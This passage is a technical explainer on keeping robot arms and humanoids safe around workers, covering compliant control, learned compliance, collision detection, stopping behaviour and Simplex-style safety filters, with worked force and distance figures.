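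At the bench, the controller can add 4.9 newtons of lift when the gripper closes on the half-kilogram housing. If the gripper has missed the housing, the extra lift raises the empty gripper by 2.5 centimetres at the softer setting. The gripper rises in the same way when the worker takes the housing, and stays raised until the controller removes the extra lift.

An engineer can also choose a different stiffness for each direction. With 200 newtons per metre sideways and 2,000 vertically, the arm gives way when the worker brushes past it and sags only a few millimetres under the housing's weight. But the arm is then stiffer in the direction in which the gripper can trap a hand against the bench top. If the target position is 10 centimetres below the point where the hand stops the gripper, the arm presses on the hand with 200 newtons.

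A moving target makes this worse. The bench policy may move its target 25 centimetres in response to one image. If a hand blocks the gripper at the start of that movement, the spring force reaches 50 newtons at the softer setting and would reach 500 at the stiffer one if the motors could supply it. Low stiffness therefore only slows the rise in force, whereas a limit on the distance between the target and the gripper caps it. At 2,000 newtons per metre, a limit of 5 centimetres keeps the spring force to 100 newtons.

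### Admittance control

In admittance control, a sensor measures the push, software calculates how far a chosen mass, spring and damper would move under it, and a stiff position loop moves the arm there. This suits industrial arms because it needs no access to the servo loop. The arm yields only to forces it can measure, so an arm with a force sensor only at its wrist won't yield to a push on its elbow.

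*CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an admittance layer on a simulated humanoid as it walked. The layer used a mass of 4 kilograms, a damping of 30 newton-seconds per metre and a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, so a steady 10-newton pull should move the wrist by 20 centimetres. The wrist moved by 18.9 centimetres on average, compared with 2.3 without the layer. However, the robot completed only 50 per cent of trials with the layer, compared with 75 per cent without it. The simulator also gave the layer exact force readings, which a real sensor cannot provide.

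Sensor noise limits how soft an admittance controller can be and how stiff an impedance controller can be. In *SoftMimic*, Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid to be accurate to within 10 newtons and 10 centimetres. Their force estimates had an average noise of 4 newtons. An admittance controller turns this into a position error of 4 newtons divided by the stiffness, so the stiffness has to be above 40 newtons per metre to keep the error under 10 centimetres. Their position estimates had a noise of 1 centimetre. An impedance controller multiplies this by the stiffness to give a force error, so the stiffness has to be below 1,000 newtons per metre to keep the error under 10 newtons.

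### Changing the mass or stiffness during the motion

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use impedance control to raise the speed that ISO/TS 15066 allows. Their controller makes the arm respond as if it had less effective mass in the direction of travel, and they use this lower mass in the speed formula. With the mass reduced to 60 per cent of its real value, a simulated Franka Panda finished a movement near a person's face in 6.7 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a conventional controller following the same rule.

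Halving the mass in this way would raise the speed limit from 0.93 to 1.28 metres per second for the 4-kilogram arm and a chest that is free to move. The extra speed is hard to justify because the feedback begins only after contact. If it came too late to affect the peak force, the chest would receive about 390 newtons instead of the permitted 280. The simulated arm stopped short of the person. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi leave stability and real impacts to future work. Until someone measures those impacts, an assessor should use the arm's physical mass.

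Changing the stiffness creates a different problem. An arm might be soft during the carry and stiffen for the grasp. If its stiffness rises from 200 to 2,000 newtons per metre while someone is holding it 5 centimetres off target, the energy in the virtual spring rises from 0.25 to 2.5 joules, and the motors supply the difference. When the person lets go, the 4-kilogram arm could reach 1.1 metres per second, ignoring damping, which is more than twice its commanded speed.

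### Capping the stored energy

One remedy is to set a limit on the robot's total energy. *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) adds the arm's kinetic energy to the energy in its virtual springs. When the sum exceeds the limit, the controller multiplies the spring stiffness by:

scale = (energy limit − kinetic energy) / spring energy

Suppose the energy limit is 0.5 joules, the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, and a hand is holding the arm still 5 centimetres from its target. The spring energy is 2.5 joules, so the stiffness is scaled by 0.2 to 400 newtons per metre, and the force falls from 100 to 20 newtons. With this limit and original stiffness, the spring cannot press with more than √(2 × 0.5 × 2,000), or about 45 newtons.

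This protection can leave a moving arm unable to correct its path. At half a metre per second, the 4-kilogram arm already has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy, so the controller would reduce the spring's stiffness to zero. The limit for a trapped hand is even lower, at about 0.13 joules, converted from the force limit. Zanella and colleagues favour energy as a safety measure partly because this conversion is direct. If the arm's kinetic energy is already above the limit, softening the spring is not enough and the arm has to slow down.

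An energy tank is a running total that limits how much energy the controller may add. Damping adds to the total, and actions such as stiffening a loaded spring subtract from it. When the total reaches zero, the controller has to block those actions. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) gives the blocked arm as a reason for using tanks, because without one, a controller that keeps acting to remove its error can build up energy without limit.

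An energy tank does not always keep a robot passive. In an impact experiment in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026), a controller with a 1-joule tank exceeded the energy that passivity allows by 1.17 joules. To reduce this risk, *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) also limits how quickly energy may flow out of the tank, and applies both limits to a learned policy during training and use. Passivity also does not limit the energy the arm already has before contact, so a heavy arm moving fast can break a bone without adding any energy during the contact.

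### Why training on a reference motion produces stiffness

An engineer can set the stiffness directly if an impedance controller runs beneath the policy. On some humanoids, a network performs most of that controller's functions, so the robot has to learn compliance in training. These networks usually learn to follow a recorded human motion, and the reward falls as the robot's body deviates from that motion. If a person pushes the robot's arm aside, the robot loses reward until the arm returns, so training favours a policy that resists the push.

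He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, derive the effect on stiffness. For a single joint, their equation reduces to:

effective stiffness = k_p × (1 − s)

Here k_p is the stiffness of the low-level controller, and s is how far the policy moves its target per degree of joint movement. If the target stays still, s is 0 and the effective stiffness is k_p. If the policy moves the target one degree against each degree of push, s is −1 and the joint is twice as stiff. If the target moves half a degree with each degree of push, s is 0.5 and the joint is half as stiff. The equation quantifies the stiffening that Bronars and colleagues observed.

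Adding random pushes to the training, without other changes, tends to make a robot yield less. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, pushed the wrist of a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid, with a handheld force gauge. Moving the arm took a peak force of 24.59 newtons when the policy had trained without pushes and 51.14 newtons when it had trained with pushes of up to 30 newtons. In simulation, Li and colleagues found that training with pushes reduced the distance a robot yielded by about a third. In both studies, the reward still favoured the original motion, so the policies trained with pushes learned to resist them.

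### Rewarding the right displacement

In SoftMimic, software first calculates how the robot's whole body should move if a given force acts on a hand and the hand behaves like a spring of a chosen stiffness. During training, the policy receives the original motion and the stiffness setting as inputs, but is rewarded for matching the calculated motion. It must infer the push from its joint and body-motion sensors. After training, a user can choose any stiffness between 40 and 1,000 newtons per metre without retraining.

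Margolis and colleagues tested the SoftMimic policy on a simulated G1 in three accidental contacts: raising an arm beside a wall, clipping a table while walking, and hitting a misplaced box. They compared it with a policy that had trained with the same pushes but was rewarded only for following the original motion. At a low stiffness setting, SoftMimic's peak contact force was roughly half the comparison policy's. The comparison policy had a measured effective stiffness of about 550 newtons per metre, which is an underestimate because the robot shuffled its feet when pushed and the measurement counted this as yielding. The real G1 also yielded in demonstrations, but the paper gives no contact forces for them.

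GentleHumanoid adds a force threshold. During training, simulated springs push or pull on the shoulders, elbows and hands, in directions taken partly from recordings of human movement. A simple model calculates how each part should move if the force driving it toward its target never exceeds a threshold of 5 to 15 newtons. The policy earns reward for matching the model's movements and contact forces. It loses reward when the force is more than 10 newtons above the threshold, so at the usual threshold of 10 newtons, the penalty begins only above 20 newtons.

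On the real G1, the force needed to move the wrist stayed near the 10-newton setting in different arm positions, far below the peaks for the two comparison policies. The robot also hugged a mannequin covered with pressure sensors, and its forces stayed steady even when the mannequin was out of position. Lu and colleagues report occasional overshoots of 1 to 3 newtons, which they attribute to differences between the simulation and the real robot. These are the best force measurements for any of the five methods, but they come from slow pushes and hugs, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a fast arm hit someone.

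*CompliantWBC* (Do, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-kilogram humanoid and included pushes on the pelvis and legs. The reward falls as the pushed body part gets farther from where a spring model would put it under the true force. Because the policy cannot measure that force directly, one network estimates it from recent movements and joint torques. A second network corrects the target position calculated from that estimate by up to 5 centimetres.

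The typical force estimate was more than twice the true force for pushes of 1 to 5 newtons, but about a fifth too low for pushes above 100 newtons. Without the correction, the robot would therefore yield too little to the hardest pushes. In 100 simulated trials, the pushed part ended up on average 2.58 centimetres from the model's position with the correction and 3.81 centimetres without it. TWIST2, a policy trained to follow motions stiffly, was 6.79 centimetres off and completed 59 per cent of its trials, compared with 98 per cent for CompliantWBC.

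These figures measure position, and Do and colleagues report no contact forces. They demonstrated five tasks on the real robot, including taking a 100-newton bar from a person, but did not measure how closely that robot followed the spring model.

### Limiting the policy's sensitivity

He and Nakamura's method, SILC, uses the stiffness equation directly. The engineer chooses a maximum stiffness for the hand or another part of the body, and software converts it into a limit for the joints. During training, the policy is penalized whenever its response to a small joint movement would make the joints stiffer than this limit. The method lets an engineer calculate the policy's stiffness in any given state instead of waiting to see how the robot reacts to a push.

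The limit did not hold in the most direct test. When a simulated G1 carried a steady 40-newton load on its hand, the policy with a maximum stiffness of 200 newtons per metre had a measured stiffness of about 400. The policy with a maximum of 1,000 measured about 1,000. The lower setting did make the hand softer, and He and Nakamura present the results as evidence of controllable compliance. But a hand twice as stiff as its stated maximum would press twice as hard at the same displacement as a hand that stayed at the maximum. The excess stiffness may arise partly because the calculation covers only the policy's immediate response to joint position and leaves out its other inputs, such as joint speed.

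In a test on the real G1, a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to the robot's hand by a rope was dropped. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with SILC, compared with 2.4 seconds for a policy trained without the stiffness penalty. The comparison policy was also trained without the usual penalty for jittery commands, which probably made SILC look better. The test measured the hand's motion but not the contact force.

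### Rewarding low force

CompliantBot trains a robot to yield without calculating how far it should move. In training, a virtual spring pulls on one part of the robot, and the policy earns more reward as the pulling force falls. When the force target is zero, the policy earns no reward for following the original motion until the pull ends. The robot can therefore learn to move an arm, bend or take a step, whichever reduces the force.

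Li and colleagues compared five policies on a simulated G1, using 224 combinations of starting pose, body part, direction and force. They applied steady pulls of 5 and 10 newtons.

| Policy | Distance yielded, steady pull | Mean force, 20 N/m spring | Trials completed, steady pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion tracking, no pushes | 10.0 cm | 7.04 N | 97.5% |
| Motion tracking with pushes | 6.8 cm | 7.06 N | 97.3% |
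| GentleHumanoid | 13.4 cm | 6.89 N | 95.3% |
| SoftMimic | 21.7 cm | 6.95 N | 90.9% |
| CompliantBot | 18.8 cm | 6.56 N | 99.8% |

SoftMimic yielded furthest but did not have the lowest spring force, so distance alone is a poor measure of how gentle a robot is. CompliantBot's force was only 7 per cent lower than the ordinary tracking policy's. The difference was larger in a separate walking test, where a spring on the wrist pulled with an average of 10.3 newtons instead of 13.5. On the real G1, the researchers showed the robot yielding to pulls at the wrist and torso but did not report the forces.

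### Learned compliance and torque limits

All five methods make a robot more likely to yield, but none guarantees a maximum contact force. A policy can learn to press too hard if the reward it gains elsewhere outweighs the penalty. CompliantWBC strictly limits its correction to 5 centimetres, but the rest of the policy can still push. The forces used in training also cover only part of what could happen at a bench. For example, a simulated spring pulling on a hand is not much like a gripper trapping a finger against a metal tray.

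The average forces in the CompliantBot tests are a particularly weak guide to injury. A three-second contact could average 6.6 newtons with a 200-newton peak lasting 20 milliseconds and a force of about 5 newtons the rest of the time. The virtual springs in those tests could not have produced such a peak because their force was capped. An assessor needs the highest force and pressure from impacts with the real robot, at full speed and in the worst pose.

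A torque limit in the motor drive applies whatever the network commands. Motor torque depends on current, and the drive can cap the current. If a joint turns the arm horizontally, and so carries none of its weight, a limit of 10 newton-metres at the joint keeps the arm from pressing steadily with more than 20 newtons half a metre away. The limit holds even for images and contacts that were not in the policy's training data.

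Torque is harder to limit in joints that hold the arm up. Suppose a shoulder needs 30 newton-metres to support the arm and has a limit of 40. It has only 10 newton-metres left for lifting, but when it drives the arm downward, gravity adds 30 to the motor's 40. The total of 70 newton-metres produces a force of 140 newtons at half a metre, which is the limit for a trapped hand. The force can be much higher when the arm is almost straight. A torque limit also does not reduce the energy of the moving arm at first impact, and it still needs a rated reliability to count as a safety function.

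For the bench arm, it is sensible to use an impedance controller with a limited distance to the target, and to set torque limits in the drives beneath it. Training the policy to yield is still worthwhile because it should make the arm reach those limits less often. There are fewer options for a humanoid because its legs need high torque to keep it upright. Torque limits low enough to limit the force of contact with its legs could make the robot fall on someone.

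## Detecting a collision and stopping safely

An arm that has pinned a hand against a bench top can keep pressing while its target position is below the hand. Soft control and torque limits reduce the force but do not end the contact. To end it, the control system has to detect the contact and interrupt the task. Most arms have no sensors on their surface, so the control system infers contact from measurements at the joints.

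### The momentum observer

A turning joint's angular momentum is its inertia multiplied by its speed, and only a torque can change it. If the motor applies 5 newton-metres for a tenth of a second and nothing else acts on the joint, the momentum rises by 0.5 newton-metre-seconds. If it rises by only 0.3, something outside the robot has opposed the motor with an average torque of 2 newton-metres.

A momentum observer is software that makes this comparison continuously. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, a survey of detection methods, give its equation, which for one joint is:

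r = K × [p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ_motor − β + r) dt]

Here p is the joint's actual momentum, and β is the torque that gravity and the arm's own motion account for. The integral is the momentum the joint should have gained, and r is the estimated outside torque. It also appears inside the integral because the expected momentum has to include any push already estimated. If the model of the arm is exact, the equation reduces to:

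rate of change of r = K × (outside torque − r)

The estimate of the outside torque approaches the true value with a time constant of 1/K, where K is the gain. A larger K makes the estimate respond faster but amplifies sensor noise. In a simulated head impact, K had to be at least 500 per second for almost immediate detection. On the real DLR arm, noise and model errors limited K to between 25 and 75 per second, which gives time constants of 13 to 40 milliseconds.

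The observer works equally well whether a program or a learned policy controls the arm, because it needs only the motor torque and the measured motion. Some simpler detectors suit only the programmed arm. One records the torques during a normal run and reports any later deviation from them, so the arm must repeat the same motion. Another calculates the expected torques from the planned path and works best when that path is smooth and fixed in advance.

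### Thresholds and false alarms

In practice r is never exactly zero, so the software reports a collision only when r exceeds a threshold. An engineer can set the threshold by running the robot through representative motions with nothing touching it, recording the largest r at each joint and adding a margin. For a programmed arm, those motions are its normal cycle. A learned policy may later move the robot faster or into a pose that the recording missed, so it needs a wider sample of motions and probably a higher threshold.

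Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues set the threshold at 10 per cent of each joint's maximum torque in their 2008 experiments with the DLR arm, described in *Collision Detection and Reaction*. For the Franka Panda's 87-newton-metre joints, the same rule would give a threshold of 8.7 newton-metres, the torque produced by a push of about 17 newtons half a metre from the joint. With K at 50, a sudden, steady push of 140 newtons at that distance would cross the threshold in about 3 milliseconds, and a push of 20 newtons in about 41. A push of 15 newtons would never cross it.

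The force needed to trigger the detector also depends on where the push lands. Ten centimetres from the joint, it would be 87 newtons. A force directed along a nearly straight arm passes close to the joint axes and produces very little torque, so the detector is least sensitive in the same pose in which a small motor torque can crush a hand.

A wrong payload setting can cause false alarms. If the model assumes an empty gripper, the half-kilogram housing held 70 centimetres from the shoulder adds 3.4 newton-metres to r, which is 40 per cent of the threshold. A 1.3-kilogram casting held at the same distance would stop the arm even with nobody near it. Software has to update the payload after each grasp, and if the gripper misses the part, the model will include weight the arm isn't carrying.

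Friction is hard to model because it changes with load and temperature. A collision detector that relies on motor current counts gearbox friction as part of the outside torque. Torque sensors on the output side of the gearbox, like those in the DLR arm, avoid most of this error.

Model errors usually change slowly, whereas an impact is sudden, so the DLR team was able to halve the threshold to 5 per cent by filtering out the slow part of the signal. The filter would also hide a slow squeeze, so the robot must monitor the unfiltered signal too.

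### Stop, float or retreat

Haddadin and colleagues tested several ways for an arm to react to a collision and compared them with continuing along its path. The arm could stop where it was, float with its motors only cancelling its weight, or retreat from the estimated force. They also tried a version of floating that used torque feedback to make the arm feel lighter, but it brought no significant improvement.

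To make the tests repeatable, the researchers drove the arm at 0.4 metres per second into a spring-mounted sled that imitated a human arm. The first force peak passed in under 25 milliseconds, and none of the arm's reactions reduced it. When the arm stopped or retreated, it moved only another 10 to 12 millimetres after the peak, but the sled sprang back and hit it again. When the arm floated, it moved further, and the contact force faded to zero in less than 400 milliseconds. The researchers recommended retreating first and then floating.

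They then tested the arm on volunteers who stood relaxed and could not see it coming. When the arm hit the chest at 0.7 metres per second, the detector triggered after about 14 milliseconds. Both stopping and floating kept the force below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero within 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons, the limit in the robot standard of the time. When the arm hit an outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, the reactions removed the pushing that followed the impact but not the first peak in force.

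The chest result is better than the two-mass formula predicts. For the 4-kilogram arm at that speed, the formula gives a peak force of about 210 newtons after 19 milliseconds, and the force would already exceed 90 per cent of that peak by the moment of detection. The real contact was evidently softer and longer than the formula assumes. The team tested speeds up to 2.7 metres per second but found the conditions hard to reproduce at that speed, so the benefit at higher speeds is less certain.

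None of the volunteers was trapped. In the closest test to clamping, the arm bent a crash-test dummy's neck at 0.2 metres per second. The force on the neck kept growing after the first impact without detection, but fell when the arm detected the collision and floated. Floating or retreating is also better than stopping when a hand is under the gripper, because an arm that holds its position can keep the hand trapped.

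The DLR team also built a gentler response for deliberate pushes. The arm slows as someone pushes against it, backs up along its path if they push harder, and floats once the force passes a higher limit. A programmed arm can back up along its stored path, but an arm run by a learned policy would have to record the positions it has just passed through.

### Learned detectors and sensing skin

Joint torques are not always enough to locate a contact. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the simple case of an arm with two joints moving in a plane. The contact has three unknowns, two components of force and a position along the link, but the joints supply only two measurements. In *Collision Detection, Identification, and Localization on the DLR SARA Robot* (2021), Iskandar, Eiberger and colleagues used redundant sensors to estimate both the force and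 its location. In *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025), a momentum observer with a tuned threshold detects the contact, and a small neural network then estimates which link was touched.

Other detectors decide whether a collision has happened with a neural network, which can replace a hand-tuned threshold. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) reviews several of them. In one comparison, the most accurate network depended on torque sensors, while two others performed well without them. Another system uses one model to estimate external torque and a network to classify the contact. Only the torque model needs retraining for different motions and speeds. This is convenient when a programmed arm is given a new task, but a learned policy can produce unfamiliar motions at any time, leaving no chance to retrain the torque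 model first.

A pressure-sensitive skin measures contact directly. It can locate a touch without a model of the arm or its payload, and it avoids the delay of the force travelling through the flexible structure to the joints. But Haddadin and colleagues considered it more practical and reliable not to add tactile sensors. At the bench, skin on the links would also miss a blow from the housing held in the gripper.

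### What detection can do in time

In a crash-test impact at 2 metres per second, the observer's estimate began to rise significantly about 5 milliseconds after the contact force did. The table compares that delay with other relevant times and gives the distance an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would cover during each if nothing slowed it.

| Event | Time | Travel at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
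| One cycle of the low-level controller | 1 ms | 0.5 mm |
| Detection in a head impact | about 5 ms | 2.5 mm |
| Whole force peak in a head impact | 4–10 ms | 2–5 mm |
| Detection in a chest impact | about 14 ms | 7 mm |
| One decision by a policy running at 50 per second | 20 ms | 1 cm |
| One decision by a policy running at 10 per second | 100 ms | 5 cm |
| Half of a one-second chunk, plus latency | 620 ms | 31 cm |

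*Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) trains an arm to avoid moving obstacles using 50 decisions a second, which is fast for a learned controller. Even at that rate, a head impact can be over before the next decision. The collision reaction therefore has to run in the low-level controller or the safety controller, and it should discard the remaining actions in the current chunk. Otherwise the arm could resume a motion based on an image from before the collision.

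Detection does little to soften the first blow to a hard body part, as the DLR crash tests showed for the head. Similarly, when the 4-kilogram arm traps a hand at 0.25 metres per second, the force peaks after only 11 milliseconds, when the detector may only just have triggered, though this peak stays just within the 140-newton limit. If the position loop then keeps pushing, the motors can raise the force past that limit. Detection can prevent this second rise and so limit clamping and pushing, but the robot still needs a speed limit to control the force of the first impact.

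### When contact is part of the task

The observer estimates outside torque, whether it comes from a tray, a fixture or a hand. In *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026), a robot uses the same kind of observer on its fingers to confirm a grasp. When a finger stalls under load, the observer detects contact and the robot begins to lift. A finger closed on the worker's thumb could produce the same signal.

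When a programmed arm presses a housing into a fixture, an engineer can tell intended contact from a collision because the force should begin at a known moment, rise at a known rate and stay within a known range. A force that comes early or climbs too fast is a reason to stop. Zhang and colleagues describe safety in such tasks as a force envelope over time, with limits on the force, its rate of change and its total impulse that can vary by phase.

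A learned policy may touch the fixture after one second in one cycle and after two in the next, approach at a different angle, or try again after a miss. All of these can be normal, so there is no planned force profile to compare the measured force with. A force threshold low enough to detect a trapped finger may stop every insertion, but raising it enough to allow the insertion may let the arm hurt the finger.

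The policy may not detect a collision either. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) tested vision-only policies and traced their recurring failures to an inability to perceive or react to contact. In tasks that required precise alignment, the policies did not make the small adjustments needed after first contact. They did open a door by its knob in every trial, so success at a task involving contact does not prove that a policy responds to force.

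A force sensor at the wrist would help at the bench. Software can calculate the joint torques that the measured wrist force should cause, and treat any remaining torque as contact further up the arm. The job never requires the elbow to touch anything, so the threshold there can be low. At the gripper, the force could come from the worker pulling on the housing, as intended, or from a hand caught against the tray. A fixed force limit below the level that would injure a trapped hand is sensible there, even if it sometimes interrupts a legitimate grasp.

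### Stop categories and stopping distance

The control software makes the robot float or retreat. When a safety function triggers a stop, the robot follows one of three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines for the company's arms.

| Category | How the robot stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and each joint brakes as fast as it can | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop | Off once the robot stands still |
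| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop | On |

A category 0 stop does not depend on the control software, but the arm can leave its path because each joint brakes separately. In a category 1 stop, a programmed arm slows down along its programmed path. An arm run by a learned policy has only the rest of its current chunk of actions to follow, which may be too short for it to stop. If it is, the low-level controller has to generate a stopping path itself, and nobody has checked whether that path would hit fixtures or hands.

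Stopping distance is how far the robot moves between the demand for a stop and standstill:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

With a 14-millisecond delay before it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, an arm needs 3.2 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second and 11.4 centimetres from 1 metre per second. *Safe Stopping Distances and Times in Industrial Robotics* measures the phases before and after deceleration begins separately. It counts a robot as stopped once its remaining movement is less than 1 millimetre and its speed is less than 1 millimetre per second.

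Manufacturers publish stopping distances for the worst conditions, with one joint moving at full speed and the arm fully extended and loaded. The figures below are for the base joint and come from ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for a heavy arm, KUKA's *KR AGILUS sixx Assembly Instructions* (2013) for a small, fast one, and ABB's *Product specification* (2020) for a small collaborative one.

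| Arm | Reach | Category 0 stop | Travel at full reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB IRB 760 | 3.2 m | 32.9° in 0.75 s | 1.8 m |
| KUKA KR 6 R900 sixx | 0.9 m | 113.6° in 0.51 s | 1.8 m |
| ABB IRB 14050 | 0.56 m | 23° in 0.37 s | 0.2 m |

The KUKA arm can lift only a small fraction of what the IRB 760 can, yet it travels just as far before it stops. In a category 1 stop, the IRB 760 moves 54.3 degrees and takes 1.19 seconds, longer than in a category 0 stop. ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for another arm warns that category 0 is not necessarily the worst case, because the result depends on load, speed and wear. Brakes wear with use, and Yaskawa's *MH24 Operating And Maintenance Manual* recommends checking the overrun once a year.

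An assessor can measure the programmed arm's stopping distance at the points where it matters. For the learned policy, the assessor has to assume the worst pose and speed the limits allow, or predict the distance as the arm moves. The stopping study trained neural networks to predict stopping distance for an arm carrying no payload. They predicted well within the range of speeds and positions in their training data but made notably larger errors outside it. Their predictions would therefore be least reliable for an unusual motion. The stopping distance also determines how far away a person has to be when the robot begins to stop.

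### Why a balancing robot cannot simply lose power

Cutting the power is a safe default for a fixed arm with brakes because the arm then stays still without energy or software. A two-legged robot needs both to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the fail-passive gap.

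Agility Robotics met this problem with Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that the third-generation robot's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller, which created a new risk of injury to people nearby.

Agility later added a safety controller and a category 1 stop to Digit, so that the robot could halt under control before losing power or when communication failed. The controller provides safety functions at PL d, according to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025). This rating covers the equipment that triggers the stop, but does not show that the robot will keep its balance while stopping. Agility still operates its deployed robots behind physical barriers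 and aims to remove the barriers with the fifth generation.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined where the reliability calculation for emergency stops no longer works. In a conventional emergency stop, two monitored switches cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. In their Unitree G1 humanoid, a wireless stop command and the robot's balancing policy replaced those switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for that combination. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five.

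The mechanical stop alone took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. The paper gives a worst-case total response of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the wireless delay is the measured maximum of 39 milliseconds. If the delay is the 192 milliseconds that the communication timeout allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A faster stop is not always safer, because a humanoid with one foot in the air may have to finish its step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can topple it.

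Two groups have trained networks to predict whether a humanoid can stop from its current state. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy to stop the robot. The policy succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated starting states taken from human movement. If the networks predict that the robot cannot stop, it switches its joints to damping so that they resist motion somewhat as it falls.

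The networks approved 3.89 per cent of the states from which the robot could not stop, and 99.78 per cent of their approvals were correct. If both figures refer to the same trials, the networks also rejected about a third of the states from which the robot could have stopped. Each of those rejections would cause an unnecessary fall, which could injure a worker standing beside the robot.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a state from which stopping would fail. On a real G1 robot, it identified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. They argue that accuracy above 99 per cent on unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2, a reliability grade comparable to PL d. The monitor reached that accuracy in simulation, at a setting that recognised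 only 62 per cent of safe states, and a test score does not establish the failure rate of the complete safety function.

In the unsafe stops in that study, the robot's feet typically stayed in place while its upper body hit something on the way to the stopping pose, which has both arms raised beside the body. Only a minority were falls. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down an object. At the bench, that is when the worker's hands and face are closest, so an assessor has to check the stopping motion for collisions as carefully as the task itself.

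## Limiting what a learned policy can command

Yielding, collision detection and emergency stops act after the arm starts to carry out a command. An engineer can also add an automatic check that examines each command before it reaches the low-level controller and can slow, redirect or refuse the motion. The check needs only the command and the positions of the arm and nearby objects.

### Policy, filter and safety controller

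Most proposals use three layers. The policy outputs a command, a safety filter changes any command that would bring the arm too close to something, and a rated safety controller stops the arm if it exceeds a fixed limit on speed, force or workspace. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a policy that proposes an action and an independent mechanism that authorises it. The safety filter runs faster than the policy, so it can correct each command in an action chunk using the arm's latest measured position.

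The safety controller can enforce a speed limit or a workspace boundary using only the sensors in the joints, because neither limit depends on where the worker is. A filter that keeps the gripper away from a hand needs the hand's position, which usually comes from cameras and often from a second neural network. An engineer can therefore build the speed limit to a rated reliability, but the filter can't be more reliable than the system that locates the hand. In the bench job, the safety controller could limit the gripper to 0.25 metres per second and keep it inside a box around the tray and the handover point. The filter would steer the arm around the worker's forearm within that box.

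*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) also argues for separate monitoring and intervention layers. It distinguishes physical safety from whether an action suits its context and whether the action matches what people intend and expect. A distance filter covers only physical safety and would not stop the arm from holding out a housing with a sharp burr facing the worker's palm.

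### A simple controller that supervises a complex one

The layered design applies the older Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller supervises a complex one that nobody can verify. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes it as a way for factories to replace control software so that faults in the new version do not halt production. Taking a majority vote among copies of a program does not protect against design errors, because every copy contains the same ones, and copies of a learned policy would likewise all fail in the same situations.

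Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, one slow but proven correct and the other fast but unverified. The fast program may rearrange the list but not alter its items, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the list is sorted correctly whatever the fast program does.

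A robot's command is harder to check because no simple test can show whether a movement is right. Simplex instead checks whether the backup controller could still recover after the command. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that simpler control laws, developed for the 747, can handle.

At the bench, the backup controller can brake. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to systems with neural networks, notes that the safe controller typically performs a simple halt. With the delay and deceleration assumed earlier, the arm needs 3.2 centimetres to stop from half a metre per second. If a monitor checks 20 times a second, the arm travels another 2.5 centimetres between checks, so the monitor has to trigger braking when a stationary hand is 5.7 centimetres away.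 Waiting until contact is imminent would be too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid the wall.

Switching abruptly between controllers can cause what Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. If the worker's hand hovers about 5.7 centimetres from the gripper, the arm repeatedly brakes and restarts. A latched design prevents this by keeping the backup controller active until a separate condition is met, such as the hand leaving the bench.

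The backup also has to keep working when the rest of the software fails. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and a crash of the shared operating system can also disable the safety controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the safety controller and the switching logic on their own processor. A robot's rated safety controller has the same separation, unlike a safety filter that shares a computer with the policy.

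### How a barrier function limits the approach speed

A barrier-function filter slows the arm gradually. It needs a safety margin, h, which is positive while the arm is safe and zero at the edge of safety. At the bench, h can be the gap between the gripper and the worker's hand. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out a condition that keeps h from falling below zero. In its simplest form, it is:

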